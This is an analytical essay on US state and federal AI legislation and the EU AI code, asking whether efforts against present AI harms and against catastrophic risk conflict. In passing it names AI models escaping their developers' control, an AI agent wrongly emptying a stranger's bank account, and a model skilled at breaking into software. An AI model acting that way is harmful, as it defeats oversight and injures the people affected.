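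Colorado's SB 205 should have scored (+, 0) but ended up close to (0, 0), except for whatever businesses did to prepare. SB 189 might do better than its critics expect on "meaningful human review" of adverse decisions. According to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, the reviewer must have authority to override the software, look at the primary evidence, be trained for the job and not simply default to the software's output. These conditions address the faults that researchers have found in human oversight.

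But a business must offer the review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and many health care organisations are largely exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite removed many of the most important safety and testing requirements. The law doesn't require anyone to check whether the software rejects too many people of a particular kind, even though a rejected applicant may get their own case reviewed.

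### Do separate bills mean that legislators see separate problems?

Legislators keep writing separate laws for present harms and catastrophic risks, which may mean they consider the two agendas independent. Some evidence supports this. Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks and signed laws on deepfakes within weeks, so he evidently didn't think he had to accept or reject both. California now has both SB 53 and the rules against discrimination in automated hiring that Curl and Rozenshtein describe, and it didn't have to repeal one to adopt the other.

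There are more mundane explanations for the separate laws. The constitutions of California and Colorado limit each bill to a single subject, which discourages large mixed laws. Separate committees, sponsors and lobby groups also produce separate bills. And a legislator could believe that the harms are closely connected and still choose two laws because one would regulate a handful of developers and the other would regulate thousands of employers and lenders.

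According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, the negotiations over SB 189 were between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about costs to business. SB 1047's supporters also faced opposition mainly from companies and from researchers who feared it would harm open models. These fights don't look much like a contest between ethics and safety. Separate bills might still compete for a legislature's time, but the texts and votes can't show whether work on one bill kept another from being written.

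### The moratorium that both agendas opposed

The two agendas could harm each other most directly through preemption. A national law on frontier models might displace state laws on discrimination or children's safety, even if its sponsors cared only about catastrophes.

In the first big preemption fight, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies couldn't work under 50 different sets of rules. To satisfy Senate procedure, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the provision to make compliance a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes.

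Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, hundreds of state legislators and hundreds of public interest groups. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who worries mainly about catastrophes, also argued against it. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it, but the state's attorney general opposed it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

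This coalition is unsurprising. As Bullock puts it, the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with essentially nothing. It scores (−, −) compared with leaving those laws in force, so each side could oppose it for its own reasons without giving up anything it wanted, much as in the agreements Sunstein describes.

Republicans tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). The next summer, someone offered one side a good deal, which was a harder test.

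### A bargain over state laws

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo regular audits by licensed outside organisations. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

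Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk at the Institute for Law & AI, considered the federal part of the draft the best framework yet proposed. He still thought the draft would do more harm than good because it might displace so many state laws. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that Trahan had said states would still handle discrimination, deception and consumer harm. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the law firm DLA Piper also expected many state laws to survive, including those on companion chatbots.

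The disagreement is about how a court would read the words "specifically regulating". Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does in practice, and cites a Supreme Court case on pig slaughter. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of certain meat instead. The court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. By the same reasoning, a state law on how companies' chatbots must treat children might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining the model.

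On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas law against developing AI to make child sexual abuse material. A court might have spared the parts of SB 189 that apply to employers and lenders, who use the software but don't develop it. The draft therefore scores (0, +) if Trahan was right about the courts. If Bullock was right, it scores (−, +) and is clearly a conflicting measure.

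Several groups focused on catastrophic risk didn't take the deal, even though their own agenda gave them reason to. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the preemption, pointing out that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

This might be solidarity, but self-interest was also a reason. Bullock was most concerned about losing the state laws that legislators would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI will be more capable and stricter rules may be politically possible. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a group worried about catastrophe could conclude that the draft gave up too many of the group's own chances to win stricter laws later. He also thought it politically foolish to trade away child-safety laws, which have powerful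 supporters, for a bill with no child-safety provisions.

### Removing the conflict

After about seven weeks of revision, the sponsors introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The new bill would displace state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers, and states would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, backed the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Lori Trahan's office. The conflict was therefore largely avoidable, since the sponsors kept the audits and gave up most of the preemption that threatened laws on present harms.

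*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that loose drafting could still affect state laws that protect patients and consumers. It also warns that the bill would preempt state laws at once, but the federal system of auditors would take years to build. In the meantime, the bill might increase the risk it was meant to reduce. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, whereas the FRONTIER Act's had no end date.

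The next dispute was almost entirely about catastrophic risk. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text that would require outside evaluators to grade the most powerful models every 180 days and let a federal court suspend one for an initial 45 days. States could no longer make their own rules on safety disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but they would keep their laws on children, privacy and civil rights.

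The draft therefore posed little threat to the present-harms agenda, but it infuriated safety advocates. The government could block a model only after persuading the court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster involving a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports two main criticisms: that this requirement would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that evaluators could certify themselves. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports that the company's head of federal affairs said the draft didn't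 include everything it would ultimately like to see in law.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a state law, in 2025 and circulated this draft, which would displace laws of that kind, in 2026. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic had said all along that it preferred federal rules.

In November Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would make federal law a floor, so that states could go further. Two stronger proposals followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three:

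- *FRONTIER Act:* independent organisations would check models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.
- *MONITOR Act,* from Senator Adam Schiff: developers would need approval before they could release an advanced model.
- *SAFE AI Act,* a discussion draft: government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The government could limit how fast a company's models improve, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

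None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The table compares the federal proposals with leaving state laws in force. Its signs are rough judgments and assume that officials would enforce each law competently.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
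| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | − | − |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI, for three years | 0 or −, depending on the courts | +, unless states would have passed something stronger |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on frontier risks, with no end date | 0, if courts read it narrowly | Perhaps − at first, then + |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Safety disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | 0 | Disputed |
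| Three proposals, late 2026 | No stronger laws | 0, or + for the SAFE AI Act | + |

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is the provision in these measures most likely to reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks. If an AI agent wrongly emptied a stranger's bank account, the victim could presumably sue, and the threat of lawsuits would also give developers a reason to prevent larger accidents.

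Dropping preemption may have lost votes. Obernolte co-led the July version of the FRONTIER Act but is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Preemption was the main attraction of the bargain for Republicans who want a single national rule, and a bill that protects every state law offers them much less. Drafters can avoid the conflict by leaving out preemption, but the resulting bill may be harder to pass.

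None of these federal proposals is law. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would take 18 months to come into force.

### How much can bills show?

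Positions on bills are better evidence of support than survey answers in one respect, because groups can lose something by taking them. Public Knowledge backed the FRONTIER Act and risked its reputation with allies who still distrusted the bill, and the groups that rejected the June draft passed up a federal audit system they wanted. But groups also take positions to bargain, and they may oppose a draft they would accept as a final offer.

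There is much less evidence about the laws' effects on harm. SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, RAISE and SB 189 have not taken effect, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. No one yet knows whether any of these laws has prevented a wrongful rejection or a disaster.

Some evidence should arrive soon. From 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives under SB 53. The summaries could show whether companies report incidents and what kinds of failure they involve, though a low number might mean either that models are safe or that companies aren't reporting. In Colorado, businesses will have to keep records of automated decisions for at least three years, so the attorney general could find out how often human reviewers reverse them. To know whether the Colorado law changed anything, researchers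 would also need to collect figures before it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

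## Do lists of shared measures hide conflicts over priority?

A list of shared measures shows what both sides will accept, but not what either side would do first or what it gave up to reach agreement. Critics have four complaints about these omissions, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### A shared label can cover a one-sided design

When people agree on "audits" or "incident reporting", someone still has to decide which harms auditors look for and which incidents count. Digital rights groups think these decisions went badly wrong in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, a compliance manual for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI).

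The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that an early draft of the code required developers to assess the risk of discrimination, but the third draft, from March 2025, made this optional. The optional list also included privacy violations and child sexual abuse material, while the compulsory list had only the four risks that remain in the final code, including weapons and loss of control.

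This choice also limited the code's other safeguards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains that developers had to define an unacceptable level of risk only for the compulsory risks. They also had to hire outside assessors, but the assessors only had to examine the risks that the developer had identified. Third-party audits appear on five of the six lists of shared measures, but an audit under this rule could leave a model's racism unexamined.

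The drafters argued that other laws deal with these risks better, including the AI Act's own chapters on high-risk uses and the EU's Digital Services Act. This division is reasonable if those laws adequately address the risks. CDT doubts that they will, because the high-risk rules apply to finished products, and a company that builds a hiring tool may be unable to fix a bias in the underlying model. The Commission's later proposal to postpone the high-risk rules strengthens CDT's case. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users.

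The drafters also tied systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and concluded that rights risks mostly don't come from those abilities. But CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against it. Civil society groups protested in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS calls the final version more balanced than earlier drafts but criticizes it for still putting private companies' interests first.

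California's SB 53 is a second example. It includes whistleblower protection, another shared measure, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this protection covers only certain catastrophic risks above the law's high threshold for deaths or damage. An employee who found that a frontier model discriminated would need protection from another law. According to a California Assembly analysis, the definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, so legal mass surveillance by the government wouldn't count.

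One response is to define "safety" more broadly, as the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson did in a 2023 editorial in Science. According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted researchers to study AI as part of the social systems around it. They argued that human rights, social justice and democracy were at stake, and that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too".

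Wang (2024) notes in *Contesting AI Safety* that the 2022 White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already treated discrimination as a safety problem. But a broad definition of safety didn't satisfy everyone concerned with present harms. Vice President Kamala Harris included threats to individuals and communities in "AI safety" in a November 2023 speech, and Chen (2023) objected in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that the speech still tied policymaking to "safe AI".

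Some people worried about catastrophe dislike the broad definition for the opposite reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, wants separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), he guesses that researchers on bias are stretching the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Nelson replies that work on safe algorithms was broad from the start, and that it was the British government that changed the definition, by narrowing it.

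Harding and Kirk-Giannini would avoid the conflict over priority by judging each effort to reduce harm on its merits. That is good advice for an analyst, but it doesn't settle who writes the details of a law. The US AI Safety Institute's mandate once ranged from nuclear weapons to workers' skills, so someone had to decide what its staff would work on first.

A better reply is that people can find these conflicts during drafting and bargain over them. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act dropped most of its preemption of state laws after consumer groups objected. But those groups were asking the sponsors to remove a threat, which is probably easier than persuading them to add a protection.

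Researchers could measure how common one-sided designs are by collecting the laws that enact shared measures and recording which harms trigger each duty. They could also check what developers report in the EU, where the AI Act counts breaches of fundamental rights law as "serious incidents" even if the code's compulsory list omits them. If developers report discrimination as well as cyberattacks, the code's critics were too pessimistic.

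### Effort spent on one measure is lost to another

Two measures can compete even if neither weakens the other. In the invented example of three bills, campaigning for the shared bill halved what the catastrophic-risk side could expect to gain, although the bill itself did no harm. The present-harms side has the same worry. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute complained that the 2023 pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", according to the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. Bender similarly told Congress that imaginary scenarios draw attention away from harms such as biased decisions in housing and the justice system.

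AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, has a deeper reason to expect competition. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. They think this "breaks down" when people treat extinction as categorically more important than present harms. They mainly criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions.

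For example, suppose a trillion people could live in the future. A programme that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million expected lives, ten times as many as a law that is certain to save 100,000 people today. Assuming a larger future population would widen the gap. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in such calculations are experts' opinions about something unprecedented, unlike the measured frequencies of a coin toss. The calculations also leave out rights, which many people think a government may not trade away for benefits elsewhere.

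They also suspect a bias in which dangers get counted. Human rights violations might erode democracy, leaving countries unable to cooperate against a later threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as an AI system with the wrong goals, but harder to model and so easier to neglect. They admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument is sound but has become less keen on using it in public, because the danger to people alive now is reason enough to act. This answers the complaint about imaginary future people, but it doesn't remove the conflict over priority. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 saves 800,000 expected lives, which is still more than 100,000 lives. So anyone who trusts such estimates may sign a shared list in good faith and still choose a catastrophic-risk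 measure whenever it competes with one that reduces present harms.

How often do they compete? The AI safety researcher Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, went through three resources:

- *Funding:* donors who care about advanced AI would be unlikely to pay for work on present problems instead. Krakovna saw "two growing pies that don't overlap very much".
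- *Talent:* someone who cares mainly about social justice is more likely to study biased algorithms than superintelligence, so the two fields attract different people.
- *Media attention:* here there was a conflict. Krakovna thought the coverage of superintelligence so bad that the press could drop the subject and give the time to current systems.

The point about donors is the strongest because it accounts for where the money would otherwise have gone. But Krakovna was writing when the safety field was very small, and didn't consider the time of legislators and their staff. That time can't easily be increased, as shown by the AI bills that still hadn't reached the House floor in 2026.

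Häggström explains how attention to one field can hurt or help another. Suppose AI ethics and AI safety each get 50 units of attention. If the total stays at 100 and safety rises to 70, ethics falls to 30. But if excitement about safety raises the total to 150 and safety gets 90, ethics rises to 60.

The limited evidence favours the second possibility. Häggström cites a 2023 study by Grunewald, which found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of the year after that spring's open letters. However, GPT-4 came out at about the same time and may have caused much of the increase. Hoes and Gilardi also found no sign in their experiments that individual readers were distracted, but this may not apply to committees, which have to divide limited time between issues.

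Better evidence would come from following the same people and budgets over time. One test is whether sponsors and their staff get more done on present harms when their bill on catastrophic risk fails early in a session. Another is whether a foundation's grants for work on discrimination shrink when it starts a programme on AI safety. If neither usually happens, work on one agenda takes little away from the other.

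### The richer side sets the agenda

The four researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" wanted less attention on "powerful digital minds" and more on the companies that claim to be building them, which they accused of rapidly centralising power (quoted by Fox Business). One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the pause letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that suited supporters of the Future of Life Institute. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

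Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy had directed a larger sum, $336 million, to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its fellowship programme placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

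This is good evidence of money and access, but not of influence over any particular decision. The Senate's leader might have picked Heinrich anyway. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that Elon Musk had no role in drafting the pause letter, and called the idea that Musk was using it to slow competitors "quite hilarious".

Money can also shape an agenda indirectly by affecting who gets invited. Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society, describing a workshop that Lazar helped organise, calls community advocacy groups a notable omission from much work on AI safety. If these groups aren't there when people draw up a list of shared measures, they can't object to what it leaves out.

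A more serious accusation is that AI companies profit from talk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts them with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. On this account, AI executives instead point to future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. Loi and colleagues add that such dangers cost a company nothing in the near term, because its profits continue as long as AI stays under control and would no longer matter to anyone if it didn't.

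Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, the Commission's president was repeating the language of the statement on extinction published that May and praising US companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives only had to notice how well the extinction story worked, and didn't need a secret plan.

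But AI had also become much more capable by then, which could have changed officials' minds without executives' influence. And any distraction didn't stop the European Parliament from approving the AI Act in March 2024 with its rules on hiring and lending intact.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that warnings about existential risk make flawed products look all-powerful, which attracts investment and feeds fears of losing a race to China. It also blames the warnings for reducing the policy debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down. The part about flawed products has held up less well, because a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which is exceptionally good at breaking into software, is dangerous whether or not the danger helps to sell it.

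Companies' behaviour on bills doesn't fit the accusation neatly either. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which was entirely about catastrophes. That would be odd if attention to catastrophes were simply good for business. A critic could answer that companies like talking about catastrophes but dislike binding rules, and Anthropic's endorsement of the weaker SB 53 is consistent with that. But then the critic's complaint is about weak laws, which people on both sides share.

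Häggström defends safety researchers by arguing that calls for the other side to get less attention come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, while safety researchers hardly ever object to ethicists' work. A critic might reply that this is probably true because safety researchers have more money and so less need to ask for attention. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence about who sets the agenda.

The strongest practical reply is that quarrelling between the two camps helps the industry. Arnold and Toner wrote their list because they feared lobbyists would win while the camps fought. Häggström sees both camps as natural allies against "accelerationists", who think that excessive caution is the main danger. But the camps don't always side with each other. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell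 argued together against Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio.

Émile Torres, another critic, would group safety advocates with accelerationists, arguing that they share the same intellectual roots and that safety advocates will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they can control it. Häggström rejects this conclusion but concedes that the heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction and kept racing.

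The defeat of the state-law moratorium in 2025 shows that a broad alliance can beat the industry. It is weaker evidence about who would lead such an alliance when it had to write its own law. To find out, researchers could trace each change in a bill, or in the EU's code, to whoever asked for it. Companies' internal documents would be even more useful, because they might show whether executives expected talk of extinction to protect them from rules on present harms.

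### Lists leave out what each side wants most

People negotiating a shared list drop any measure that one of them won't sign. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) shows how far apart the core demands can be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt to AI development, or very strict limits on it. Gebru's institute, DAIR, wants communities harmed by technology to help shape it, and to be able to refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one text from each organisation, so their comparison can't show how many people on either side share these demands.

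Other prominent figures and groups ask for just as much. Yudkowsky wants an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs (quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*). In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute calls for rejecting the industry's whole approach to large-scale AI and welcomes the US government's antitrust victory over Google. It would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful. None of the ten measures compared across the six lists is a halt, a right of refusal or the break-up of a company.

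For someone who thinks a halt is the only adequate response, a list of audits and disclosure rules could be worse than no list if legislators enact those measures and consider the problem solved. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging the two fields, accept that confrontation may be better when compromise would weaken governance.

A broad coalition might also lose votes. Albergotti reports that one person at a March 2024 meeting of a White House advisory committee worried that "AI safety" would become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI", which could hurt uncontroversial work on bioweapons. Most Republicans in the Maryland survey supported rules against present harms too, which gives some reason to doubt that a broad coalition would lose votes. But Republican politicians may be harder to persuade than Republican voters.

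The other camp may not always be the one refusing to sign. A halt to large training runs would stop the same companies that the AI Now Institute wants to restrain. The two camps might still disagree about who should enforce the halt, or about a version that left those companies in control of today's models. But legislators and the companies themselves are much bigger obstacles to both the halt and the institute's demands, so a list of measures meant to pass soon would leave them out even if the two camps agreed.

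People can also sign a list of shared measures while still disagreeing about priorities. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors endorsed watermarking in the same statement that attacked the Future of Life Institute's outlook. Axbom (2023) quotes them as saying they were not surprised to see such a letter from a "longtermist organization" whose vision of the future includes "radically enhanced posthumans". Gebru and Myers West later signed the FAccT statement alongside three people who work on catastrophic risk, Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy. That statement asked for "sound policy" without naming a law, so signing it required little compromise. Joint opposition to the moratorium is better evidence, because the groups involved kept pushing for their own bills.

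Groups negotiating a shared list could make its omissions visible by each writing down their first choice beforehand and publishing those choices next to the agreed measures. Researchers could later check whether the groups that signed kept campaigning for what the list left out, such as a halt or antitrust cases. The groups have given up little by signing if they still spend as much on those campaigns, but if the campaigns fade, the list has replaced the measures they wanted most.
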